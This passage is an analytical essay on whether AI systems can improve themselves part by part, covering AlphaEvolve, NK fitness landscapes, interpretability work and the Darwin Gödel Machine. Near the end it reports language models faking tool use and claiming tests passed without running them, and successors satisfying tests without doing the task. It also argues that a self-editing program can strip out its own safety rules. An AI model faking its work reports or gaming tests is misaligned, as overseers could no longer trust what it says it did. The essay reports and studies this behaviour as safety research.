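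A similar limit applies to quality. Suppose the index finds the right record for 90 percent of faults, and the planner fixes 70 percent of faults when it has the right record and none when it doesn't. The agent then fixes 63 percent of faults, and a perfect index would raise this only to 70 percent.

### Knowing what each part is for

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows what its memory index is for. When Yudkowsky gave writing a better memory algorithm as an example of self-improvement, a reader questioned this assumption by asking how "better" would be measured.

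Yudkowsky replied that a reasonably sophisticated AI would have something like an internal economy. It would give computer time to its memory system only because it had beliefs about why remembering is useful and which other mental tasks depend on it. So it would know what a piece of its code did, and could judge a new version by how much that work contributed to its goals. He conceded that an AI without such insight would find it harder to rewrite itself, and that human programmers would probably do most of the improving.

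This is a good answer for an AI designed in labelled parts, or one that has worked out what its parts do. It describes what such an AI would need but doesn't show that anyone can build one. It also helps less with a trained network, whose parts aren't labelled.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, had already suggested what the parts of a mind might be. He described intelligence as a large system of specialised, interdependent parts and rejected the search for a single simple principle behind it. He arranged the parts in five levels: code, sensory modalities such as vision, concepts, thoughts, and deliberation, which people notice as the voice in their heads.

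The choice of level matters because a bad division can make an easy task hopeless. A computer adds two 32-bit numbers by applying a few rules to their bits. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who don't know about the bits and instead try to store the answer to every possible sum in a table, which would need eighteen billion billion entries. Correcting the entries one at a time would never lead them to the short procedure that makes the table unnecessary.

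Yudkowsky also did not think that a designer should always change one part at a time. Suppose an eye needs five genes, and each is present in 20 percent of a population, independently of the others. Only one individual in 3,125 will have all five. Evolution has difficulty assembling such a combination unless each gene is already useful on its own, but a designer can plan several new components together. This goes beyond the simple reductionist method because the designer has to understand how the new components will fit together.

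He compared the parts of a mind to organs. Someone whose heart is removed doesn't become less efficient but stops functioning altogether. Yet surgeons can replace a heart, so a part can be indispensable and still be replaceable. The comparison also shows why interfaces matter, since a patient's body may reject a transplanted heart that pumps well. A designer who listed pumping as the only requirement would miss others that the body relies on.

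### Assembling an understanding from limited views

Some questions about a successor seem to require knowledge of the whole system. The factored cognition hypothesis is that people or machines can break difficult thinking into small, mostly independent tasks. If it is true, many workers could answer these questions together even if each saw only a small piece. The idea became prominent in AI safety through Paul Christiano's proposals for supervising AI systems on tasks too large for one person to check.

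Suppose a successor's code fills a million pages, and a worker can read ten pages and write a one-page report on them. A hundred thousand workers report on the code, ten thousand report on those reports, and so on. After six rounds and 111,111 reports, one page describes the whole program, and nobody has read more than ten pages at a time. Whoever reads that last page can send questions back down to the workers who read the relevant code.

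This works only if each report keeps what later readers need. If a fault arises from a line on page 12 and another on page 800,000, neither line may look important to the worker who reads it, and the workers may leave both out of their reports before anyone sees them together. The hypothesis is therefore strongest for nearly decomposable systems, where a short summary of each part is enough to work out how it affects the others.

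The experimental results are mixed. In 2020 the research organisation Ought had groups of people evaluate short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. The group could reject some false claims because somebody noticed an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, so the method was unreliable even for arguments of a few steps.

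In 2021 OpenAI tested a similar idea on books. It trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then to summarise groups of summaries until one remained. The results were usually sensible, and for about 5 percent of books they were as good as summaries by people who had read the whole book. Many of the others read more like lists of events than coherent accounts. Current language models are far more capable and can read much longer texts at once, so the low success rate is weak evidence about what they could do. The loss of coherence is more informative, because we would expect it when no single worker sees how distant passages are connected.

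### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a practical example of improvement by parts. It uses language models to rewrite selected pieces of a program, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe. A user marks the blocks of code that the system may change, and the rest stays fixed. The user also writes an evaluation function, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

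1. It selects a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with others that may provide ideas.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt for a language model.
3. The model proposes edits, specifying which lines to replace and what to put in their place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, scores the new program and adds it to the database.

This is a form of evolutionary search in which a language model writes the variants. The 2025 version used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a more capable one to produce better ones.

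One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved was a kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out a heavily used calculation on a particular kind of chip. This one multiplies large matrices by dividing them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the tiles. The rule affects only how the kernel divides the work, so a bad rule would slow the kernel down but wouldn't change the calculation. Novikov and colleagues used half of the matrix shapes they had collected to guide the search and the other half to test the resulting rule.

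The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the rule that experts had designed, and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. By Amdahl's law, these figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 percent of training time, so even an instantaneous kernel would have saved no more than that. Novikov says in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* that the team looks for critical pieces where a speedup will have the most impact, so this was probably one of the better targets.

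The 1 percent saving is valuable to a company that spends heavily on training, but it is a small step towards recursive self-improvement. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of that size, and most of them would have to come from other parts. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that feedback into the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months.

The same method improved the rule that helps Google's data centres assign jobs to machines. The scheduler first finds the machines that can run a job, and the rule only ranks them, so even a terrible rule couldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory. AlphaEvolve found a formula that fits in a few lines of code and recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. The engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read and understand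 it.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The system had also improved a rule for managing stored data in Google's Spanner database, which cut extra writes by 20 percent. In two days it found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. Meta has a comparable system for kernels. In one case study in *KernelEvolve* (2025), most of the tested configurations ran 1.2 to 2 times as fast as the baseline, and none ran slower.

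These cases support the interface argument well. AlphaEvolve improved a kernel used to train Gemini without any model of how Gemini works, and the improved kernel now helps to train later versions. But people chose the part, marked the code that could change and wrote the evaluation function. An AI that improved itself unaided would have to do all three.

Writing the measure can be the hardest step. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and ways of scoring that would guide the system to valid solutions. For a kernel, the measure is mostly running time. For the repair agent's planner, it would have to capture whatever the company wants from a repair, including things nobody thought to write down. Novikov and colleagues name the need for an automatic evaluator as AlphaEvolve's main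 limitation.

AlphaEvolve's results also give holists some support. Novikov and colleagues had it search for faster ways to multiply matrices, and compared the full system with a version that could change only one component, the function that scores errors during the search. The restricted version did worse. The full system's best-known changes involved several components at once and took 15 rounds of edits. Some of these changes may have worked only in combination. But the comparison doesn't show how many, because a system that can edit more code also has more chances to find changes that are useful on their own.

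## What if the behaviour depends on how all the parts interact?

The repair agent could replace its planner, index and learner separately because each had a clear job and its own measure of success. Holists doubt that intelligent systems can be divided so cleanly. They think a component's contribution depends on everything around it, so one that helps in the current system may be useless in its successor. If they're right, a system that tested its components one at a time would learn little about how to improve. It would need to understand the whole system, which it can't do according to the dilemma.

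Someone who argues this way may be making any of three claims:

- Entanglement: the parts interact so strongly that nobody can judge one without the others.
- Incompressibility: the system has no useful description shorter than itself.
- Strong emergence: the whole has powers that its parts and their arrangement do not determine.

So far, reductionism has meant a view about how to understand and improve a system. Philosophers also use the word for the view that a thing's parts and their arrangement determine everything it does, which only strong emergence denies. Even if that view is true of a system, entanglement and incompressibility can make the system take a lot of work to improve.

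Strong emergence is implausible in a computer program. At each step, the contents of memory and the next instruction, together with any input or random bits, determine what the machine does. For a program to have a power that these didn't determine, the machine would have to deviate from its instructions. Living things may be different, but a holist about self-modifying programs doesn't need to settle that.

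Entanglement and incompressibility don't imply each other. A modern cipher fits into a few pages of code, but changing one bit of its key changes about half the bits of its output, so a codebreaker can't correct a wrong key one bit at a time. A telephone directory, by contrast, can't be made much shorter without losing some of its numbers, but a clerk can correct one number without looking at the rest. Improving the directory still takes a lot of work, because correcting one entry doesn't help with the next, so a million errors take a million corrections.

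### Two changes that work only together

Entanglement is the bigger obstacle to improvement by parts, and it can arise with only two parts. Suppose the repair agent fixes 63 of 100 test faults. It has written a new memory index that returns each record as a table instead of a paragraph, and a new planner designed to read tables. The old planner misreads many tables, and the new planner does badly with paragraphs. The four possible agents fix these numbers of faults:

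| | Old planner | New planner |
|---|---|---|
| Old index | 63 | 45 |
| New index | 50 | 75 |

The new index alone lowers the score by 13 and the new planner alone lowers it by 18, so the agent will reject both if it tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements. Adding these effects gives a forecast of 32 for the two together, but the real score is 75. The other 43 points come from the interaction, and the agent can discover them only by testing both changes at once.

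Biologists call this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis. Epistasis means that the effect of one gene depends on other genes. Here each change is harmful alone but helpful once the other has been made. Biologists also picture the scores of all possible versions as a landscape, in which a peak is a version that no single change can improve. The old agent is on one peak and the fully new agent is on a higher one.

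A landscape can't have more than one peak without reciprocal sign epistasis, but *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (2026) points out that the pattern doesn't guarantee several peaks. An extra part may create a route on which every step raises the score. Suppose the agent adds a translator that turns tables into paragraphs. A few of the old records are already tables, so the score rises to 64. The agent can then install the new index (68), install the new planner (74), and finally remove the translator, which now only wastes time (75). Without the translator, installing either the new index or the new planner alone would still lower the score.

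### Kauffman's NK model

In the late 1980s, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues proposed a model that shows what happens as more parts of a system interact. Each system has N parts, and each part has two versions, 0 and 1, so there are 2ᴺ possible systems. A system's score is the average of its parts' contributions. Each part's contribution depends on its own version and on the versions of K other parts. The contribution is a random number, usually between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each combination of these versions. With K = 2, for example, each part has eight random contributions, one for each combination of three versions.

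With N = 10, there are 1,024 systems. If K = 0, the parts are independent and the landscape has a single peak. Anyone can find it with 11 tests, one of the starting system and ten more switching one part at a time to its other version, and then combining the better version of each part.

If K = 9, every part depends on every other, so switching any part replaces all ten contributions with new random numbers. The 1,024 scores are then independent of one another. A system has ten neighbours that differ from it in one part, and it is a peak if it has the highest score of the eleven. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is 1 in 11. The expected number of peaks is therefore 1,024/11, or about 93. *Local Optima Networks* (2014) gives the general formula for maximal interaction:

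2ᴺ / (N + 1)

For a hundred parts, this is about 10²⁸ peaks. A system that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements usually gets stuck after a few steps, as *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007) notes. The number of peaks can still grow exponentially with N when the parts interact less. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025) cites proofs of this, including for a case where each part depends on only one other.

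Interaction also makes the best system better, though much harder to find. With ten independent parts, the single peak has an average score of 0.67, because each part keeps the better of two random numbers. With K = 9, a typical peak scores slightly less, about 0.65, but the highest one scores nearly 0.8.

A system can also escape many peaks by changing more than one part at a time. Suppose it tests all 10 single changes and all 45 pairs. A version is then a peak only if it beats 55 others, so the expected number of peaks falls from 93 to 1,024/56, or about 18. If the system also tests the 120 triples, the expected number falls to about six. Each step then takes 55 tests with pairs, or 175 with triples, instead of ten. Understanding can reduce the number of tests. For example, an agent that knows its planner reads what its index writes has a good reason to test that pair first.

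Nobody has found an efficient way to find the best version in every case. Edward Weinberger proved that for K of 3 or more, it is NP-complete to determine whether any version scores above a given value. An efficient method that worked in every case would therefore also solve thousands of other problems for which no efficient method is known. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) points out that this result doesn't show whether a local peak is hard to find. A self-improving system below a peak needs only one helpful change, but on a peak it has to determine whether any version scores above its present value, which is the problem Weinberger studied.

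The model's random contributions make high K a worst case for ordinary software, which programmers try to keep nearly decomposable. A system can also measure how strongly its parts interact by making the same change to several versions of itself that differ in one other part and checking whether the effect stays about the same. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* uses the correlation between such effects, γ, which is 1 when parts are independent and 0 when every score is random. For one class of landscapes, γ and the number of parts are enough to calculate the expected number of peaks.

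### "Changing anything changes everything"

Engineers have met the same problem in ordinary machine-learning systems, where people make the changes. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described their experience at Google and named the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything." A trained model combines its inputs, so changing one can change how much weight the others should get. The principle also applies to learning settings, the choice of training data and nearly every other adjustment.

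They warn that improving a component can make the whole system worse. Suppose three models vote on each answer, each is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. An engineer then replaces one model with another that is right 85 percent of the time, but whose mistakes all fall on questions that a particular one of the remaining models also gets wrong. Those two models are now wrong together in 15 percent of cases and outvote the third, and the majority's accuracy falls to 84 percent.

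Corrections can cause the same trouble. Suppose a model overestimates every repair by ten minutes, and another team adds a second model that subtracts ten. If somebody then fixes the first model, the final estimate will be ten minutes too low. With several layers of such corrections, improving any single model can make the whole system worse, which Sculley and colleagues call an "improvement deadlock." Engineers have to change the layers together, as they do the index and planner in the table.

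Some interactions also can't be found by examining the component alone. If a model's predictions are stored in a shared file, other programs may use them without the model's makers knowing. Old code can be dangerous too, as when the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

The slogan overstates the case, and the paper describes several remedies. Engineers can restrict who uses a model's output, keep serving a frozen copy of an input until they have checked the new version, and monitor predictions for sudden changes. These measures restore something like an interface, though they require upkeep and the frozen copies can become outdated. The paper is good evidence that learned components entangle easily, but weaker evidence that engineers can't separate them again.

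### Can a system modify the part that does the modifying?

One component interacts with all the others because it makes and judges the changes to them. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) argues that every modification needs something to stay unmodified, which Perrier calls a supplement, after the philosopher Jacques Derrida. Otherwise, there would be no basis for calling the result a changed version of the old system instead of a different system. For ordinary software, records outside the program can provide this continuity. Perrier asks what happens when a system can also rewrite the tests it uses to recognise itself.

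The argument represents a system's state as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and describes three operations on it:

- U updates the system.
- D labels its parts, so that one can tell them apart.
- R builds the system's representation of itself out of those labels.

Two operations commute if their order makes no difference. Perrier defines a supplement as anything that commutes with U, because the update then preserves it. The main theorem says that if R is built from D and things that U preserves, then

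UR − RU = a sum of terms that each contain (UD − DU)

So an update that disturbs the labels will usually also disturb the system's picture of itself, unless the terms cancel or vanish. Perrier calls a system class A if U disturbs every labelled part and R depends on the labels in this way. Such a system has no identity that all three operations preserve. Perrier compares it to the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", and argues that a superintelligence able to modify any part of itself would belong to class A. The Darwin Gödel Machine only approaches class A, because part of its evaluation stays fixed.

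The algebra is correct, but a trivial change can satisfy the definition. Suppose a program has two folders with contents (a, b). Let D multiply the first by 1 and the second by 2, let U swap them, and let R be the same as D. Swapping and then multiplying gives (b, 2a), while multiplying and then swapping gives (2b, a). The operations don't commute, and the swap disturbs both folders, so this is class A. Yet if the program also updates its references to the folders, it runs as before, and a second swap restores the original. Losing identity in Perrier's sense therefore doesn't mean anything has gone wrong.

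The step from superintelligence to class A also has a gap. A system that can modify anything in itself has, for each part, an update that changes it, but class A requires a single update that changes every part at once. The repair agent replaced all three of its parts, but never all at once.

Zhang and colleagues show how this can work even for the kernel, the part of a program that carries out modifications. They agree that a program can't safely overwrite the instruction it is executing with arbitrary content. But it can replace the whole kernel in three steps. First it stores the new kernel as inactive data. Then it changes the setting that determines which kernel runs next. Finally, the new kernel takes control and overwrites the old one. Something stays fixed during each step, but it doesn't have to be the same thing throughout.

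The liar comparison fails for a similar reason. The liar is contradictory because its truth value must equal its own opposite, whereas a program that changes its evaluator has one evaluator before the change and another afterwards. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes turning the timeless circle of self-reference into a spiral through time. It discusses Peter Suber's work on laws that govern their own amendment, and his game Nomic, in which changing the rules is a move made under the current rules.

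Perrier is right on a narrower point, that a system needs a fixed standard while it judges a change. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) also argues this. If an old criterion approves its replacement, that approval is only as good as the old criterion. Approval at each step also doesn't guarantee that the first criterion would approve the final result. Suppose the repair agent requires a 90 percent success rate, and each version of this rule allows the next to lower the required rate by one percentage point. After thirty approved changes, the required rate is 60 percent, which the original rule would have rejected.

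Zhang and colleagues conclude that a program able to rewrite all of its own text can't contain an unbreakable safety rule, because some sequence of changes would remove the rule or the code that enforces it. The program may never make those changes, but a rule that must hold whatever the program does has to be enforced from outside, by something the program can't write to, such as the fixed gate at the top of Amin's tower.

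### Reading a neural network in parts

A trained neural network seems to be the holist's best example, because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a pattern of activity across many neurons.

A small network might represent three features with two neurons. The activity pattern for cats is (1, 0), for cars (−0.5, 0.87), and for contracts (−0.5, −0.87). If the first neuron's value is −0.5, the topic might be cars or contracts, and telling them apart requires looking at the second neuron too. But if all three features are equally active, the patterns add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once.

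If the behaviour depends on how all the parts interact, nobody can understand the network neuron by neuron. But it could still have understandable parts, and the useful ones may be patterns across neurons. Someone who studies single neurons may be making the same mistake as Yudkowsky's imaginary researchers, who studied addition as a table of answers instead of looking at the bits.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) tried to find better parts. The researchers trained a more interpretable component to imitate an 18-layer language model's multi-layer perceptrons, the blocks of neurons between its attention layers. They put this component into a replacement model and traced how its features influenced one another on the way to an answer. The resulting graph can explain how the replacement reaches an answer, but the original may work differently wherever the imitation is imperfect. Anthropic's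 researchers felt that these graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples came from those successes.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, describes a different way to divide a model. For each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, the method finds a direction in the model's internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word or fragment, now or later. The researchers average this effect over a thousand texts to separate a general readiness to mention something from its use in one sentence. They use the term "J-space" for the part of the activity that a few of these directions can describe.

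The researchers then tested the effect of changing this activity. In one example, they asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the expected answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

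Another experiment tested for something close to an interface. If many parts of the network read the same internal record of "France", replacing it with "China" should change the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. It did, but across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded only 76 times at ordinary strength and 101 times at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the method may fail to find how it represents them.

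The J-space plays a larger role in reasoning than its share of the variance in the model's activity suggests, which is at most 10 percent. For 90 questions with an intermediate step, the researchers divided the model's representation of that step into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer on 61 percent of trials, although that part usually accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the representation's variance. Swapping the rest changed the answer on 28 percent of trials, and on 6 percent when the researchers prevented the change from spreading into the J-space.

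Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The method finds only concepts that correspond to single entries in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network. The researchers say the method gives an approximate and incomplete picture of the structure they are looking for.

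These results are evidence against the strongest form of entanglement, because the researchers could predict the effects of changing a small, identifiable part of the model's activity. The results can't be combined into a single percentage of the model's behaviour that is understood, because a quarter of prompts, 70 percent of swaps and 10 percent of variance are shares of different things.

The researchers also used this partial understanding to improve a model. They reasoned that if the model's silent reasoning relies on things it might say later, training what it would say could change how it thinks. They trained it to state ethical principles when somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, which they hadn't directly trained. Concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space, and removing them largely reversed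 the improvement. The researchers had designed a successful change without a model of the whole network, but they still relied on training to set the network's individual numbers.

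## Without understanding, is blind variation and testing all that remains?

Anthropic's training on ethical principles was partly design and partly search, because the researchers had a theory of what to train but left the network's individual numbers to training. The dilemma's fourth premise allows only deliberate design or blind variation and testing, so it leaves out this case and much of what engineers do to improve AI systems, which falls between the two.

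### From random mutation to proof

Suppose the repair agent's memory index has a bug, and fixing it requires changing five particular characters in a thousand-character program. A blind method picks five positions at random and replaces each character with a random one from an alphabet of 100. Each attempt has about a 1 in 8 × 10²² chance of hitting the fix. A test would immediately show that the corrected program works, but in practice the agent would never produce that program to test.

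A language model trained on code does much better than blind variation, because it has learned from many programs what usually works. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an early system, Evolution through Large Models, that used such models to propose mutations. AlphaEvolve works similarly. The model may not understand why a particular proposal will succeed, but if one proposal in a hundred fixes the bug, the agent needs only about a hundred tests on average.

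An agent with a theory can predict some effects of a change before testing it. For example, binary search finds an entry in a sorted list of a million with at most 20 comparisons, while checking the entries one by one can take a million, so the agent can predict that sorting the list will make searches faster. It still has reason to test the change, because the list might be updated so often that keeping it sorted takes more time than it saves. A proof that the change is worthwhile, such as the Gödel machine requires, can replace the test if the proof's assumptions are true.

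So "evolved" and "designed" are ends of a range, and a change's place on it depends on how much the system knows about the change before testing it. How a system finds a change is also separate from why it accepts it. Amin's gate would accept a randomly generated change if it came with a valid proof. A system can therefore search half blindly and still require strong evidence before it hands over to a successor.

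### Does real novelty depend on luck?

In a LessWrong discussion of self-improving AI, one user argued that intelligence and evolution differ less than they seem to. Intelligence can pursue goals, plan ahead and reach designs whose intermediate forms would all be useless. But it can't aim at an idea that nobody has had yet, so the user thought that both depend on luck for anything really new. Evolution might benefit from being blind, since it tries things that a rational agent would dismiss. The user compared intelligence to a searchlight whose reach would have to grow more with each generation than the distance between discoveries does for self-improvement to accelerate.

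Another user replied that goals, foresight and the ability to cross gaps are already very large differences. An intelligent agent can also experiment directly and copy solutions others have found, and writing has been so useful to humans because it helps with such things. The agent can even use blind search as a tool, by running a genetic algorithm.

The first user is right that nobody can plan to have a particular new idea, but some methods need far more luck than others. Random typing needs about 10²³ attempts to fix the index, while the language model needs about a hundred. Planning, experiments and copying all reduce the number of attempts.

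The searchlight comparison is a better argument because it concerns speed. If each generation searches ten times more efficiently but the next discovery is a hundred times harder to find, each generation takes ten times as long as the last. Self-improvement would then continue but slow down. Neither user had evidence about these rates, and they don't follow from intelligence being better than evolution.

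### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a program that edits its own code and relies on tests instead of proofs. It begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, instructions and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views files or overwrites them whole. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores are more likely to be chosen, and so are agents with few working children.
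2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed, including the results of tests that the parent never saw. It proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts more, and the best agents on one of the two benchmarks attempt 200.
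5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where s is its score as a fraction and n is the number of its working children. An agent that scores 50 percent and has no children is about ten times as likely to be chosen as a childless one that scores 20 percent. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two have almost equal chances. No agent's chance falls to zero unless it gets a perfect score, so the system can return to a version that looked unpromising.

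All the self-editing used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the underlying language model, and its learned parameters never changed. The rules for the archive and for choosing parents were also fixed. The system could rewrite only the agent's tools, instructions and ways of working. For example, one child replaced the tool that overwrote whole files with one that replaces a chosen piece of text. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best.

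Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot of programming tasks in several languages. The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark. They also tried versions of the system with one feature removed or changed. The table gives the best scores, with Polyglot measured on a sample of 50 tasks:

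| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version without an archive hardly improved, because one bad change held back every agent that came after it. The full system could go through worse agents to reach better ones. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents.

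The Polyglot scores also show why the best result of a search needs a second test. The winning agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50-task sample but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about the same on both. We would expect some of that drop when a system tries many agents on a small sample and keeps the one with the highest score.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues then gave the evolved agents different language models, and found that some improvements carried over very well and others hardly at all. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0 percent on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5 percent. On Polyglot, where the search had tested agents with OpenAI's o3-mini, the first agent scored 35.6 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the evolved one only 36.8 percent.

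SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of its problems during training. OpenAI also found that at least 59.4 percent of the 138 often-failed problems it examined had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. The first and last agents used the same frozen model and faced the same tests, so these faults probably don't explain the whole rise from 20 to 50 percent. But the scores are a poor measure of programming ability, and faulty tests can favour agents that guess what the tests expect.

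### Did the feedback direct the changes?

The Darwin Gödel Machine looks more like design than evolution in that each change begins with a diagnosis of a failure. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested whether the diagnosis made a difference. The idea for the test comes from Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück's experiment on whether mutations in bacteria respond to the conditions that select them.

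The system usually picks at random which of the parent's failures to show. If the failure shown does not influence the change, the child should be no more likely to fix it than any other. In the public records, He found 145 changes that allowed this comparison. The child fixed the failure shown 12 times, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The shortfall could easily be luck, but there is no sign of an advantage. A real advantage of eight percentage points would probably have shown up.

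This is partly because the instructions call for improvements that aren't specific to one problem. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of a whole file. He points out that a change can be useful without being directed in this sense, for instance if it removes a cause that all the failures share.

Out of 58 SWE-bench tasks, a typical change fixed about seven and broke about six. In a simulation, changes that were no better than neutral on average, but varied as much as the real ones, gave a median best score of 51 percent, against 50 percent in the real run. Selection among good and bad changes is therefore enough to explain the rise, although the simulation doesn't rule out other contributions. In nine out of ten simulated runs, the best score fell between 37 and 65 percent, so a single run that reaches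 50 percent is weak evidence of an advantage over one that reaches 39.

These results put the Darwin Gödel Machine nearer to evolution than its diagnoses suggest, but its changes were far from blind. About half of its attempts on SWE-bench produced an agent that could still edit code, which random changes to characters would almost never do. He also ran controlled experiments in which small language models revised their own instructions. Qwen3-4B was 20 percentage points more likely to fix a failure when shown that failure than when given feedback about a similar one. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and could have been due to chance. Feedback can therefore direct a change, but fixing the failure often didn't raise the score on new questions.

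### Does a better agent have better descendants?

A self-improving system needs successors that can produce good successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that scores higher on programming tasks will also be better at editing itself, since self-editing is a programming task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score does not reliably predict how much its line of descendants will improve.

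Suppose agent A scores 40 percent and its descendants average 35, while agent B scores 30 and its descendants average 45. A system that compares only the agents' own scores will keep working from A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead rates an agent by combining the scores of its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. A new agent has no descendants, so the system must build some before it can rate the agent this way. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem from the Huxley-Gödel Machine work that, under certain assumptions, a system with the true value of this rating for every agent could simulate a Gödel machine.

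As Schmidhuber explains in *Goedel Machines*, a Gödel machine's proof that a change is useful also covers the effects on all later changes. A benchmark score does not measure these effects.

He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine found that an agent's score was a fair guide to how well its children would score, because they inherited about two thirds of their parents' advantage. But it was a poor guide to how much the children would improve on their parents, because high-scoring agents didn't make better changes. If anything, their changes helped slightly less, though this could be chance.

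*Hyperagents* (2026) tries to solve this problem by letting the system edit its own method of improvement. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, getting better at programming is supposed to make an agent better at editing itself. That reasoning fails for other tasks, because learning to write better poems doesn't teach an agent to edit code. The newer system therefore puts the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program that it can edit. The second part can read the whole archive and propose changes that may help only many generations later.

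### What a clean test record establishes

All these systems accept changes because of test results, so the assurance they offer is limited by what tests can establish. Suppose a new planner for lift repairs goes through n independent trials without making a dangerous mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after n clean trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95 percent confidence, meaning that a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time.

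After 300 clean trials, the repair company can be fairly confident that the planner fails less than 1 percent of the time. But at 2,000 repairs a month, a failure rate just under 1 percent would mean nearly 20 dangerous mistakes a month. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need three million clean trials.

The rule also assumes that the company tests only one planner. Suppose it has 20 candidates, each with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent, and will install any that completes 300 trials without a failure. Each has a 4.9 percent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 63 percent. A system that keeps making variants until one passes will eventually accept one that was merely lucky unless it retests the winner on new cases.

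Some failures take too long to appear in trials. The planner might slowly fill its memory and start losing safety notes after 100,000 repairs. If every trial begins with an empty memory, the company could run a million trials without seeing the problem. The 3/n rule would still correctly bound the failure rate of a planner with an empty memory, but that bound wouldn't apply to the planner in use after 50 months, when it reaches its 100,000th repair. The commenter who worried in 2009 that variants could pass their tests and go wrong much later was right.

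Other failures escape testing because the successor learns to satisfy the test without doing what the test is for. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found an example when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from making up tool use. When given a very long text to read, the language model sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result without running anything. It might report that all the tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the researchers had the program insert special markers whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a record of tool use.

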